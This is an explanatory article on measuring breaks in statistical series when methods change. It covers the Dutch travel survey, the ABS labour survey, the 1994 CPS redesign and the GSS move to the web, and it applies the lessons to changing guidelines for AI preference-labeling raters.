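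A factorial design tests every combination. For a guideline and an interface, that means four groups:

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Old guideline | 1,000 labels | 1,000 labels |
| New guideline | 1,000 labels | 1,000 labels |

The developer can now estimate the effect of each change separately and see whether the changes interact, for example because raters only notice a new guideline passage when the new screen displays it. But the estimate of the whole break is less precise. It is still the difference between the group with everything old and the group with everything new, and each now has 1,000 labels instead of 2,000, so the standard error in the example rises from about 1.5 to 2.1 points. With three changes, there are eight groups of 500 labels and the standard error reaches 3 points.

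Van den Brakel and colleagues therefore recommend small experiments first to find out what each change does, followed by a two-arm run to measure their total effect. A compromise is to put most of the labels in the all-old and all-new groups and only a few in the mixed ones. This preserves the precision of the estimate of the whole break, but the estimates of the separate effects are imprecise.

Separate estimates for subgroups need even larger samples. In a 2007 test for the census of England and Wales, statisticians compared hand and postal delivery of forms, and forms with and without an income question. To detect a 2-point difference in the response rate with 95% power, they would have needed 200,000 households for the income question, where they wanted a single estimate, and 600,000 for delivery, where they wanted an estimate for each of five types of area. The test could include only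 100,000. Similarly, a developer that wants to detect a 2-point break in each of five topics needs about 9,700 labels per arm for each topic.

Analysts often take the shortcut of assuming that the overall break applies to every subgroup, which looks risky for preference labels. A new guideline passage on medical advice, for example, should affect medical prompts far more than requests for poems. The Dutch statisticians planned to make this assumption for 25 police regions. A test found no significant differences between regions, but van den Brakel and colleagues concede that such a test has too little power to detect them.

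### Why the new instrument has to stay frozen

During the run, someone will notice a confusing sentence in the new guideline and want to fix it. Fixing it then would mix two different breaks in one estimate. If the original version causes a break of 5 points and the improved version a break of 1, and the fix comes halfway through, the estimate will be 3 points, which is wrong for both. The developer would have to discard the first half of the data or start again. Van den Brakel and colleagues warn that by this stage there is often no time or money for a second large experiment.

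A pilot should find such problems before the parallel run starts. One week of pretesting before a Dutch experiment on when to telephone people exposed many practical problems that would have distorted the results. The pilot's data shouldn't go into the estimate of the break.

Answers to raters' questions can change how they judge, so freezing a labeling guideline includes freezing those answers as well as the document. The developer could hold new answers until the run is over, or at least record when each one went out. This applies to both the old and new guidelines, because a change to either arm changes the difference between them.

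Raters also need time to get used to a new guideline. Their first labels may reflect temporary confusion rather than the lasting break. Van den Brakel and colleagues suggest thorough training and allow for dropping the first period from the analysis. The developer should decide how long that period is before seeing any results, to avoid choosing the cutoff that makes the break look smallest.

### Switching over in stages

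An organization can also use a parallel run to move to the new method. The Dutch National Travel Survey did this in 1998. Its response rate had fallen to about 55% under the old design, which used telephone interviews and mailed travel diaries. The new design used simpler paper questionnaires, with telephone calls to encourage and help people. It was unclear whether the staff could keep up the calls for 13,000 addresses a month.

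Statistics Netherlands increased the monthly sample to 14,650 addresses and divided them at random. For the first half of 1998, it assigned 13,000 to the old design and 1,650 to the new one. It then gradually reversed this split and switched completely to the new design in 1999. The new design had a response rate of more than 70%. Because so many more people took part than in the old one, the break probably included a selection effect as well as a measurement effect.

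The lopsided split was safe but inefficient. If every address had replied, a split of 13,000 and 1,650 addresses would have measured the break about as precisely as an even split of 5,900 addresses in total. Van den Brakel and colleagues say that blocking by the survey's existing strata would have been more efficient than the simple random division. The official figures for 1998 became less precise because they came from the old arm, which was shrinking.

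The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) replaced pen and paper with laptops in its Labour Force Survey in a similar way. ABS's *Embedded experiments in repeated and overlapping surveys* (2009) explains that an interviewer couldn't use both methods in the same month. The ABS therefore chose interviewers at random to switch completely. According to ABS's *Implementation of computer assisted interviewing in the Labour Force Survey* (2005), 10% switched in October 2003. The share was due to rise to 40% in February 2004, but technical problems delayed some states until April. It reached 70% in June and 100% in August.

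With 10% of interviewers on laptops, a failure would have done little damage to the published figures, but a 10–90 split gives only about 36% as much information about the break as an even split of the same sample. A 40–60 split gives 96% as much, so the middle stages provided most of the evidence. Most households also stayed in the sample from one month to the next, so ABS could compare answers from many of the same households before and after their interviewer switched to a laptop.

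ABS found no sign of a break. Its tests had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 percentage points on the unemployment rate, with a 10% false-alarm rate, so a smaller break could have gone unnoticed. The result was plausible because ABS had designed the laptop questionnaire to match the paper one as closely as possible. In an earlier change, in 1996 and 1997, ABS moved from face-to-face to telephone interviews, converting an eighth of the sample each month. That time, its *Australian Economic Indicators* (1997) reported a consistent difference in estimated employment.

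A weakness of phasing in is that no pen-and-paper group is left for comparison once every interviewer has switched. This was already the case in August 2004, during the last stage, when software problems on the laptops contributed to a drop in the response rate and the survey slightly understated employment.

For a later redesign, ABS wanted to detect a much smaller break, equal to one standard error of the monthly unemployment figure. That was about 19,500 people, or 2.5% of the unemployed. Van den Brakel and colleagues report that detecting it would take 18 months of running both surveys at full size.

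The long duration follows from the formula. To be detected with 80% power at a 5% significance level, a break has to be 2.8 times its standard error. In a single month, the difference between two full-size surveys has a standard error 1.4 times that of either survey. To detect a break as small as one survey's standard error, the agency has to reduce the standard error of the difference by a factor of about 4, which takes about 16 independent months. Australian households stay in the survey for eight months, so the months aren't independent. The same calculation applies to a developer with 2,000 labels a month. Its monthly standard error is about 1.1 points, and it would need nearly 16 months of double labeling to detect a break that small. *Using state space models as a statistical impact measurement of survey redesigns* (Zhang, van den Brakel and Tam, 2019) describes how combining a smaller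 run with a time-series model can reduce the cost.

ABS used a phase-in again when it moved the survey to a new online system in 2026. *Modernising the Labour Force Survey* (ABS, 2026) describes a field test with 2,000 households, followed by a gradual switch between April and August. This time the groups that switched were households entering the survey, so in April everyone on the new system was also being interviewed for the first time. Simply comparing them with the other households would mix the effect of the system with the effect of being new to the survey, and ABS would need past data on first interviews to separate the two.

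ABS detected no change in the headline employment figures. But it found that people might be interpreting a question about current education differently, according to ABS's *Update on the Labour Force Modernisation and future release plans* (2026). ABS asks this question of 15- to 24-year-olds who aren't in high school, and it stopped publishing the results while it investigated.

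## The Current Population Survey redesign and the effect of the parallel run itself

In the early 1990s, a parallel run led the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) to expect a break of about half a percentage point in the unemployment rate. Although the run was long and carefully planned, the estimate was wrong. BLS discovered the error only because it kept the side sample going for another five months, using the old method.

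The Current Population Survey covers about 60,000 households a month, and before the redesign its questionnaire had barely changed since 1967. Polivka and Miller (1998) explain in *The CPS after the Redesign* that interviewers chose their opening question partly by looking at the respondent. They asked someone who "appears to be a homemaker" about keeping house, and someone who looked young about going to school. The new questionnaire dropped this practice and ran on laptops, which could bring up a household's earlier answers.

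A national commission recommended revisions in the 1970s, and the agencies tested several of them in the 1980s. But they delayed the change and kept the old questions, partly because they had no money for a bridging study with a large parallel run to measure the effect.

This time the agencies had the money for a parallel run. From July 1992 to December 1993, the Census Bureau used the new method in a separate sample of about 12,000 households a month, while the main survey kept the old one. Cohany, Polivka and Rothgeb report in *Revisions in the Current Population Survey Effective January 1994* that the unemployment rate in the separate sample averaged 0.5 percentage points higher during 1993, with monthly gaps of 0.1 to 0.7 points. The run couldn't separate the effect of the new wording from that of the switch from paper to laptops, because the agencies couldn't afford to put the old questionnaire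 on laptops and the new one was too complicated for paper.

The agencies then began to use the estimate. New population weights, which scale the sample up to match the census, would add another 0.1 percentage points, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the combined effect at 0.56 points. *What Would the Unemployment Rate Have Been* (Miller, 1994), published that February, gives monthly estimates of the rate the redesigned survey might have found before the changeover. Its estimate for December 1993 is 7.0%, against an official rate of 6.4%.

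### The swap

In January 1994 the main survey moved to the new method, and the side sample moved to the old paper questionnaire until May. A design in which two groups swap instruments partway through is called a crossover. BLS mainly wanted to know what the old method would have found in 1994. If the new method raised the unemployment rate by half a point, the side sample's rate should now have fallen to about half a point below the main survey's.

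It stayed above. The economist Gary Solon gives the average rates in a comment printed with Polivka and Miller's paper:

| | Main survey | Side sample | Side minus main |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1992 to December 1993 | 6.931% (old method) | 7.405% (new method) | 0.474 |
| January to May 1994 | 6.681% (new method) | 6.993% (old method) | 0.312 |

The side sample had higher unemployment whichever method the interviewers used, so most of the original gap probably came from something about the side study itself. This is the parallel-run effect, which Polivka and Miller call a "parallel survey effect".

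The two gaps are enough to estimate both effects. Write m for the method effect, which is the break BLS wanted to measure, and s for the parallel-run effect. Before the swap, the side sample had both the new method and whatever was peculiar to the side study:

gap before = s + m = 0.474

After the swap, the side sample still had its peculiarity, but the main survey had the new method:

gap after = s − m = 0.312

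Adding the equations and halving gives s = 0.393, and subtracting and halving gives m = 0.081. Real changes in unemployment cancel out, as in any parallel run.

Polivka and Miller used a more elaborate version of this calculation to allow for correlation between months, since three-quarters of the households in one month's sample were also in the next month's. They estimated a parallel-run effect of 0.41 points, which was significant at the 1% level, and a method effect of 0.079 points, with a standard error of 0.076, which was not significant. The 95% confidence interval for the method effect runs from about −0.07 to 0.23 and excludes the original prediction by a wide margin.

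Solon's simpler calculation gives a standard error of 0.044. He found little correlation between the errors in successive monthly gaps, and wondered whether Polivka and Miller had assumed too much correlation. Even with this smaller standard error, the method effect isn't quite significant at the 5% level.

Solon's figures also imply a standard error of about 0.044 for the first gap alone, which puts the half-point break more than ten standard errors from zero. A larger side sample would have reduced the already small random error, but BLS would still have been estimating the wrong quantity.

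The timing of the swap affected precision because the analysis used 15 months before it and only five after. If the monthly errors were independent, splitting the same 20 months evenly would have reduced the standard error by about 13%.

### The assumptions behind the estimate

The simple algebra assumes that each method had the same effect before and after the swap. Polivka and Miller start from a model that doesn't assume this:

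recorded rate = month + survey + method + sampling error

The model has 26 unknowns: 20 month terms, one for the true unemployment rate in each month, two survey terms, and four method terms. It needs four method terms because the old and new methods each have one effect before January 1994 and another from then on. There are 40 recorded rates, but the month terms account for any movement that both samples share, so only the gap between the samples can be used to estimate the survey and method terms.

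Polivka and Miller use the main survey under the old method as the baseline, which sets one survey term and one method term to zero. Apart from the month terms, four unknowns remain: the parallel-run effect, the new method's effect before the swap, its effect afterwards, and any change in how the old method worked after the swap. The data supply only two average gaps. The model is therefore not identified, meaning that no amount of extra data from the same design would determine all four unknowns, and it needs two further restrictions.

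Polivka and Miller list three reasonable pairs. Applied to Solon's averages, they have these implications:

| Assumption | What the two gaps then imply |
|---|---|
| No parallel-run effect, and the new method's effect stayed the same | The new method added 0.47 points, and the old method gave rates 0.79 points higher in 1994 than before |
| No parallel-run effect, and the old method's effect stayed the same | The new method added 0.47 points before 1994 and subtracted 0.31 points afterwards |
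| Both methods' effects stayed the same | The new method added 0.08 points, and being in the side sample added 0.39 |

All three explanations fit the gaps perfectly, so choosing between them requires other information. Polivka and Miller chose the third because the agencies had done everything they could to apply each method in the same way in both samples. The other two explanations also seem odd, because it is hard to see why an unchanged paper questionnaire would suddenly produce an unemployment rate 0.79 points higher, or why the effect of a new one would reverse on January 1.

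They also tried to relax the third assumption by replacing the 20 separate months with a smooth trend. In principle, this let them estimate one more unknown, but the standard errors became too large for the estimate to be useful.

Better support came from outside the side sample. Polivka and Miller cite a model by Tiller and Welch, who used payroll data and unemployment insurance claims to predict the unemployment rate the old survey would have found in 1994. The redesigned survey's rate was only about 0.08 points higher. Tiller and Welch's figure includes the effect of the new population weights, which added about 0.1 points, and Polivka and Miller's 0.079 doesn't, so the two results agree less closely than they appear to. Without the weights, Tiller and Welch's figure would be close to zero. Both results are still far below half a point.

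The third assumption is probably not exactly true either. Before the swap, the main survey's regular interviewers used the old questionnaire. After it, only 26% of the side sample's field interviewers had used that questionnaire before, and most of the rest were new hires. If inexperience had led the side sample's interviewers to overstate the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points, the estimated method effect would be 0.05 points too low and the estimated parallel-run effect 0.05 points too high. Only an enormous error of this kind could reconcile the estimates with the original prediction.

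### A small total with large changes inside it

A break near zero in the overall rate didn't mean that people were answering the new questionnaire as they had answered the old one. Polivka and Miller estimated separate effects for dozens of other figures:

| | 1993 average under the old method | Estimated method effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, everyone | 6.8% | +0.08 (not significant) |
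| Unemployment rate, ages 25–54 | 5.8% | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Unemployment rate, ages 55–64 | 4.7% | +0.50 |
| Unemployment rate, ages 65 and over | 3.2% | +1.52 |
| Share of the unemployed who were returning to the job market | 24.6% | +7.79 |
| Share of the unemployed who were entering it for the first time | 10.0% | −4.01 |
| Share of the unemployed out of work for 15 weeks or more | 34.9% | +5.58 |
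| Share of workers who were part-time | 17.5% | +1.73 |

The unemployment rate of people aged 65 and over rose by nearly half. Retired people had often complained that the old questions were irritating. The new questionnaire let them say at once that they were retired, then asked whether they currently wanted a job. Polivka and Miller suggest that less irritation and a direct question led more of them to mention that they had been looking for work. The overall unemployment rate hardly changed because older people made up a small part of the labor force.

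Chance is an unlikely explanation. The table of unemployment rates has 24 overlapping groups, so about one might be significant at the 5% level by chance. Five were, and all five consisted of people aged 55 or over.

The recorded reasons for unemployment changed even more. The old survey classed people as "new entrants" to the job market if they had never held a full-time job for at least two weeks, even if they had years of part-time work. The new survey classed people as new entrants only if they had never worked at all. It also asked what people were doing before they started looking for work, instead of whether they had lost or quit a job. Stricter checks on who counted as laid off may have contributed too.

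Because these reasons are reported as shares of the unemployed, their breaks must sum to zero. An analyst who knew the exact break in the unemployment rate still couldn't infer the breaks in these shares from it. The same would be true of a preference dataset in which raters choose a main reason for each judgment. A new guideline could leave the share preferring the cautious answer at 61% while changing many of the recorded reasons from "more accurate" to "less risky".

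Computerization also changed how long people appeared to have been out of work. Under the old method, interviewers asked again each month, and only 26% of people who were unemployed two months in a row gave a second answer three to five weeks longer than the first. Under the new method, interviewers asked once, and the computer then added four or five weeks automatically. People could also answer in months or years instead of weeks, which seems to have increased reported durations too.

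The swap also corrected figures that had seemed to behave as expected. The side sample mostly showed higher employment among women than the main survey before January 1994 and lower employment afterwards, as it should if the new method found more working women. From the original parallel run, BLS had expected the share of women with jobs to rise by 0.7 points and the share of men to fall by 0.6. After allowing for the parallel-run effect, Polivka and Miller estimated a rise of 0.84 points for women, equivalent to about 750,000 more women in work, and a fall of 0.25 points for men, less than half of what BLS had expected. A reversal between the two surveys therefore shows that there is a method effect, but the gap in either period can still be the wrong size.

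### Why the side sample differed

Polivka and Miller suggest three causes: the two samples were drawn differently, different people supervised the interviewers, and everyone in the side study may have behaved differently because they knew it was an experiment, which is often called a Hawthorne effect.

The parallel survey's sample design came from a national crime survey and represented the country as a whole, whereas the main survey also had to represent each state. Any unusual feature of the areas in the parallel survey would have remained after the swap, because its sample stayed the same.

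The main survey and the side study had separate supervisors, and in focus groups some supervisors volunteered that interviewers on the main survey had larger caseloads. Those interviewers had less time to go back to households that hadn't responded, while the side study's supervisors had more time to deal with problems in the field. If people who are hard to reach are also more likely to be unemployed, the side study's extra effort would raise its measured unemployment rate through a selection effect. This is the most convincing explanation, but nobody measured how much of the 0.41 points it accounts for.

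The samples also differed in how many interviews were handled by central call centers, and this difference reversed after the swap. Before the swap, call centers handled 18% of the side sample and about 9% of the main survey. By May 1994 they handled 14.5% of the main survey, while only 9% of the side sample was eligible for call center interviews. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had estimated that a 5.5-point difference in this share could move the unemployment rate by 0.08 percentage points. Call centers may therefore have added to the gap before the swap, but they can't explain why it persisted afterward.

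A developer could easily create its own parallel-run effect by giving a new guideline to a small side team with a dedicated manager, a light workload and quick replies to its questions. Those raters may read each answer more carefully than the main team does, and so notice more medical risks. The developer would then attribute the effect of their extra care to the guideline.

Randomly assigning the side team's raters to the old or new guideline would avoid this problem without a swap. Both groups would then have the parallel-run effect, so the difference between them would be (s + m) − s = m. This design needs more side labels, and it still assumes that the special conditions affect both groups equally. For example, extra reading time might matter more with a long guideline than with a short one.

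### Carryover in a crossover

When a survey switches methods, people may keep answering as they did under the first one. In January 1994, 88% of the households in the side sample had already answered the new questionnaire, most of them as recently as December. By May the share had fallen to 50%, and none of those households had answered it in April. The main survey had the same problem in reverse, since its households had switched from the old questionnaire to the new one.

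Polivka and Miller argue that carryover wasn't distorting the results. If it had been, the gap between the samples should have shrunk or changed sign as new households replaced experienced ones, and on average it did neither. They therefore kept all the households, which preserved the sample size and captured anything peculiar to the original side sample. But five monthly gaps are a weak test, because the gap had varied from 0.1 to 0.7 points during 1993.

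The algebra gives a better idea of how much damage carryover could have done. Suppose that a fraction c of each sample's previous method effect persisted after the swap. The side sample would still show c × m of the new method's effect, and the main survey would show only (1 − c) × m. The estimates then become:

estimated method effect = (1 − c) × m

estimated parallel-run effect = s + c × m

Carryover therefore makes the estimate of the method effect too small and adds the missing part to the estimate of the parallel-run effect. The original half-point prediction could be right, with a parallel-run effect of zero, only if c were 0.83.

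That is more carryover than the households could have produced. Because the sample rotated, an average of about 65% of households over the five months had experienced the other method. If all of them had answered exactly as before, c would be only 0.65, the method effect would be 0.23 points and the parallel-run effect 0.24. Even in this extreme case, the parallel-run effect is as large as the break.

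Carryover is likely to be uneven with a labeling guideline, because only the raters who return to the old guideline have to forget the new passage. If they retain half of the passage's effect, a crossover would estimate a true break of 5 points as 3.75. The developer could avoid this by bringing in new raters for the old guideline after the swap, but they might differ from the original side team, in which case the parallel-run effect would no longer cancel out.

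### The official series and the move to the web

BLS never revised the official series for the redesign. It did reissue the figures for 1990 to 1993 with the new population weights, but Polivka and Miller offered their adjustment factors only to help people compare data from before and after 1994. Leaving the series alone did little harm to the overall unemployment rate. Adjusting it in February 1994 would have unnecessarily raised past unemployment by about half a percentage point. But anyone who compares data on older workers or reasons for unemployment across 1994 without the factors will mistake effects of the new questionnaire for changes in the labor market.

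The next large break in the series may come from online responses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026) says that response rates have fallen from the low-90 percent range to the upper-60 percent range over 15 years. In-person interviews are also becoming more expensive. BLS and the Census Bureau want to let people answer online, but they worry that people will answer a question about job searches differently on a screen than they would with an interviewer.

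So far the agencies have mainly tested whether web collection works. A field test in 2025 included about 16,000 respondents. The Census Bureau's *Current Population Survey (CPS) 2026 Field Test* describes a second test, with 10,000 cases in which people could answer online or to an interviewer and 8,000 in which they could answer only online. The Census Bureau keeps these answers out of the main survey because it doesn't know how they would affect the official figures. BLS says that neither agency has yet run a test with the size or design needed to measure how web collection affects the estimates.

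To measure the effect of the redesign, BLS proposed in April 2026 to run a second survey of 45,000 households a month for about 18 months, alongside the official Current Population Survey. Two months of data would be enough to detect a gap of 0.25 percentage points between the two surveys' unemployment rates. BLS plans to publish experimental estimates from the second survey, move the web questionnaire into the official survey, and eventually add the extra households to the official sample.

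This sample would be almost four times as large as the one in 1992, which would reduce random error but not remove a parallel-run effect. The second survey would have its own interviewers and supervisors, as the side sample did in 1992. This is sensible because borrowing staff from the official survey could damage the official BLS figures. But if separate staff caused much of the 0.41-point effect last time, they could do so again, and an effect of that size would be easy to mistake for a break.

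BLS's report says the earlier parallel survey reassured users that changes in the official figures reflected changes in the economy. It doesn't mention that the first estimate from that survey was wrong. The new plan includes neither a swap nor an old-method group within the second survey, which would serve the same purpose.

BLS also intends to modify the questionnaire and procedures during the run, so it would need to freeze the final version for the last part of the run to get a clean estimate. With six months of data from the frozen version, BLS could detect a gap as small as about 0.14 points if the months were independent. Because the monthly samples share households, the smallest detectable gap would be somewhat larger.

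The timetable depends on funding. BLS and the Census Bureau estimated that the whole plan would cost about $60 million a year. The Census Bureau was receiving $4.4 million a year for modernizing the survey, and a letter published by the Office of Senator Kelly (2026) asked for $20 million for fiscal year 2027. The Census Project's *FRN for the Current Population Survey 2026 Field Test* (2026) quotes an official aim to phase in changes in 2027 and 2028, but the April plan doesn't add the web questionnaire to the official survey until the plan's third year. According to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau to Host Webinar on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026), the agencies scheduled a public update for November 10.

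## The General Social Survey's move to the web

Since 1972 the General Social Survey (GSS) has asked Americans about subjects such as religion, crime and trust in institutions, mostly through interviews in their homes. In early 2020 the pandemic made home visits unsafe, so NORC, the research organization at the University of Chicago that runs the survey, turned that year's round into a web survey, with telephone interviews as a backup. NORC had a few months to plan the change, whereas the Bureau of Labor Statistics had years to plan its parallel run. The survey ran from December 2020 to May 2021, and NORC calls it the 2021 GSS.

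NORC couldn't run face-to-face interviews alongside the 2021 web survey. It had face-to-face results from 2018 and web results from 2021, but no face-to-face results from 2021. It therefore couldn't separate the effect of the mode change from real changes in opinion, and people had many reasons to change their minds during the pandemic.

### What changed in 2021

NORC's *2021 GSS (Cross-section Study) Documentation and Public Use File Codebook* (2021) describes several simultaneous changes. A letter with a web link replaced the interviewer's visit. Interviewers used to list the adults in a household and pick one at random. In the letter, NORC instead asked for the adult with the most recent birthday, and some households may have picked someone else. NORC also reworded many questions for the screen. Interviewers could always record "don't know", but the web version didn't offer it for opinion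 questions, so people without an opinion had to skip the question or pick an answer.

The response rate fell to 17.4%, with 4,032 people completing the survey. In 2018 it was 59.5%, according to Tanenbaum, Geistwhite and Wells (2023), in *A Nonresponse Bias Analysis of the 2021 General Social Survey*. A low response rate does no harm if the people who don't answer resemble those who do. If they don't, the error is:

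bias = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' average − nonrespondents' average)

Suppose the share of deeply religious people is 5 points lower among respondents than among nonrespondents. The survey would understate the share by 2.0 points at the 2018 response rate and by 4.1 points at the 2021 rate. The share would appear to fall by about 2 points even if nobody had changed their views. The 5-point gap may itself have changed, because the people who open the door to an interviewer aren't necessarily the people who type in a web address from a letter.

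NORC weights the sample to match the population by education, sex, age, region, race and ethnicity. This corrects some imbalances, such as the drop in the unweighted share of Black respondents from 16.4% in 2018 to 12.3% in 2021. But weighting can't correct for differences in response within these groups, for example if more religious people were less likely to answer the invitation letter than less religious people of the same age, race and education.

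NORC asks researchers who use the 2021 data to include a warning that differences from earlier rounds may reflect real change, the new methods, or both. NORC's *What's New in 2024* extends the warning to the 2022 and 2024 rounds, which combined web and face-to-face interviews.

### Who answered and how they answered

A change of mode can produce both a selection effect and a measurement effect. Write W for the people who answer a web survey and F for the people who answer a face-to-face one. The break then splits like this:

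W's web answers − F's in-person answers = (W's web answers − W's in-person answers) + (W's in-person answers − F's in-person answers)

The first bracket on the right is the measurement effect, and the second is the selection effect. Both contain the answers that web respondents would have given to an interviewer, which the survey doesn't collect. To separate the two effects, researchers have to estimate those missing answers or find a case where one effect is negligible.

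In the 2021 survey, 50.8% of web respondents were married, compared with 40.3% of telephone respondents. NORC warns that several explanations are possible, but few people misreport their own marital status, so most of this gap is probably a selection effect. Differences in reported opinions and religious habits are harder to interpret because people may well describe these differently to an interviewer.

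A panel, which interviews the same people repeatedly, can help identify selection effects. In 2020 NORC also recontacted people who had taken part in 2016 or 2018, this time mainly on the web. It had earlier answers from everyone it contacted, including those who now didn't respond, so researchers can compare the earlier answers of people who came back with those of people who didn't. Both groups gave those answers under the old method, so a difference between them is a selection effect.

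In *Switch to Web-Based Surveys During COVID-19 Pandemic Left Out the Most Religious*, Schnabel, Bock and Hout (2024) use panel respondents to argue that an apparent collapse in intense religion came largely from who answered the web survey. Religion Watch's *Current Research* reports on a talk in which Schnabel described the people who tended not to finish web surveys as "disillusioned, disadvantaged, disinformed, and disconnected". After he allowed for these dropouts, intense religiosity had risen slightly in 2021 instead of falling.

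The panel is good evidence that the web survey lost religious people, but weaker evidence of how many. Everyone in the panel had already agreed to at least one interview, while the people sampled in 2021 were receiving their first letter from NORC. People who ignore a web survey after giving an interview may differ from people who ignore a first letter.

Tanenbaum and colleagues also looked for a selection effect by comparing 2,216 people who answered on the day the invitation arrived with 200 who took at least 30 days, assuming that late respondents resemble nonrespondents. Late respondents were more likely to be aged 25 to 44, Hispanic or without a college degree, but did not differ significantly in religion. The researchers conclude that there is "insufficient evidence" of a substantial increase in nonresponse bias.

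This is weak evidence against Schnabel's argument. With only 200 late respondents, the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 10 points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. It also leaves out devout people who would never answer the survey, since even the late respondents eventually did.

### The religion questions

The web survey probably changed people's answers too. Pew Research Center (2021) found that respondents in its online panel appeared less religious than those in its telephone surveys, possibly because people tend to report more religiosity to a live interviewer. *Experimental evidence on the effect of mixed-mode survey designs on item measurement*, which includes two British studies of young adults, also found that people gave more negative answers to sensitive questions on the web than in person.

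The wording and layout also changed. According to Religion Watch, the web version newly displayed "somewhat strong" as an option when asking how strong a person's religion was. Someone who would have told an interviewer "strong" might choose this middle option online, which would lower the reported share with a strong religion even though that person is no less religious.

Schapiro (2026), in *Recent Changes in GSS Questions on Religion*, describes another change. Interviewers used to name Protestant, Catholic and Jewish as examples when they asked for a person's religion. From 2021 the question was simply "What is your religious preference?" Web respondents could see a list of options, but when interviewers returned in 2022, they read out the short question without showing a list. These are the unweighted results by mode:

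| | 2018 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protestant, face to face | 50.2% | – | 45.4% | 49.9% |
| Protestant, web | – | 39.0% | 36.1% | 38.4% |
| No religion, face to face | 22.9% | – | 24.3% | 20.7% |
| No religion, web | – | 29.7% | 32.7% | 32.5% |

Across all modes, the share of Protestants fell from 48.9% in 2018 to 40.2% in 2021. The share among face-to-face respondents looks much steadier and had almost returned to its 2018 level by 2024. But respondents partly chose their mode, so those interviewed face-to-face in 2018 and 2024 may be rather different groups.

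The shorter question may explain some of the 2022 fall in the Protestant share among face-to-face respondents, since they no longer heard the word "Protestant". But they no longer heard "Catholic" either, and the Catholic share barely changed. The Protestant share also recovered in 2024, although interviewers still had no list to show. Schapiro finds it difficult to separate the effect of the wording from real change in such a turbulent period.

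In Christian Today's *Did faith fall off a cliff during COVID?*, Ryan Burge, who studies religion and politics, suggests that people are more honest on the web and that the earlier in-person rounds undercounted the nonreligious. If he is right, much of the apparent decline also comes from the switch to the web, but the web figure is more accurate. Even a perfect parallel run of both methods in 2021 wouldn't have shown which was more accurate.

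Researchers can measure real change by interviewing the same people in the same mode each time. The Survey Center on American Life (2023) did this in 2022, when it reinterviewed people about religion online or by telephone, as before. Changes in the mode or in who is interviewed then don't affect the comparison, except through people who drop out.

### The 2022 experiment

Once interviewers could visit homes again, NORC ran an experiment. It randomly assigned households to one of two sequences. In one, people could first answer on the web, and interviewers then visited some of those who hadn't responded. In the other, interviewers visited first, and people who hadn't responded could then answer on the web. The results come from Wells, Christian and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Web and Face-to-face Sequential Data Collection Designs*:

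| | Web first | Face to face first |
|---|---|---|
| Households sampled | 11,168 | 3,844 |
| People who completed the survey | 2,004 | 1,540 |
| Share answering on the web | 60% | 28% |
| Share answering face to face | 31% | 62% |
| Weighted response rate | 50.8% | 49.9% |

The rest answered by telephone or in a mixture of modes. To save money, NORC followed up only about 20% of the nonrespondents in the web-first sequence and weighted each of those households to represent about five. This is why the response rate is 50.8% even though 2,004 is only 18% of 11,168.

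Wells and colleagues compared 614 response categories from 177 questions. When they counted only people who had answered in the first mode offered, 30% of the differences between the sequences were statistically significant, and many questions differed by more than 10 points. When they included the follow-up, fewer than 4% were significant, which is about what chance alone would produce at the 5% level. The number of significant demographic differences also fell, from nine to one.

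For any single question, the full comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 5 points or more, and allowing for the weights would raise that threshold. The 614 results together are stronger evidence. If the sequences had typically differed by just one standard error, about 17% of the results would have been significant. So there probably weren't widespread differences of even 2 or 3 points.

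A completed interview did cost about 50% more in the face-to-face-first sequence than in the web-first one. NORC repeated the experiment in 2024, with 1,511 completed surveys from the face-to-face-first sequence and 1,798 from the web-first one, according to the data page *modesequence*. NORC says that adding these results didn't change the conclusions.

### Why the sequences agree when the modes may not

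The experiment compared two mixtures of web and face-to-face answers. If web answers differ from face-to-face answers by b points because of a measurement effect, the resulting difference between the sequences is:

difference between sequences = b × (web share in one sequence − web share in the other)

With the 60% and 28% in the table, a large measurement effect of 10 points would produce a difference of only 3.2 points. But those percentages are unweighted, while Wells and colleagues weighted their estimates. In the web-first sequence, the 619 people interviewed face to face count for about five times as much as the 1,208 who answered on the web.

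After weighting, the web share in the web-first sequence is therefore about a quarter. A second rough calculation gives a similar figure, since web respondents were about 11% of the sampled households and the weighted response rate was 51%. In the face-to-face-first sequence, the web share was 28%. The two sequences had almost the same mix of modes, so a measurement effect of 10 points would have changed the difference between their estimates by less than a point.

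So the sequences would have agreed whether or not people answer differently on the web. Wells and colleagues suggest that the follow-up helped because it brought in different kinds of people. But it also added answers given in the other mode, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. The finding is still useful to NORC, which can choose the cheaper sequence without much affecting its estimates. But a developer could easily misread a similar result. If raters can start on either of two interfaces and then switch, and both groups end up using the new one for a quarter of their labels, a close match between the groups gives the developer almost no information about the break.

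Comparing respondents by the mode they were offered first is closer to comparing a web survey with a face-to-face survey. NORC assigned the first mode at random, so the significant differences were effects of that assignment. But they combine selection and measurement effects. Before the follow-up, web respondents were more likely to be White, married and college educated, and they may have differed in ways that the weights don't cover.

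NORC's *Mode Sensitivity in the 2022 GSS* compares people who answered in different modes, adjusting for demographics and the sequence of modes they were assigned. It lists 23 of 163 variables as likely to be sensitive to mode and another 21 as needing investigation. Web respondents expressed less confidence in some institutions and were more likely to choose the ends of the scale on several spending questions. They also reported much less religious activity and belief.

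Some of these differences clearly come from the questionnaire's design. The web question about the ideal number of children lists "As many as you want" as an option, while interviewers record this answer only if someone volunteers it. But NORC warns against treating the differences as pure mode effects. Someone who answers only after an interviewer visits and offers a larger incentive isn't comparable to someone who answers the first letter, even if they have the same age and education.

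### What the 2022 experiment can't recover about 2021

NORC intended the 2022 experiment to help connect the 2018 and 2021 data with future rounds, but it can't replace a face-to-face arm in 2021. Neither sequence repeats the 2018 method, because even the one that started face to face got more than a quarter of its answers from the web. NORC also moved people to the web sooner than planned in areas where it struggled to hire interviewers.

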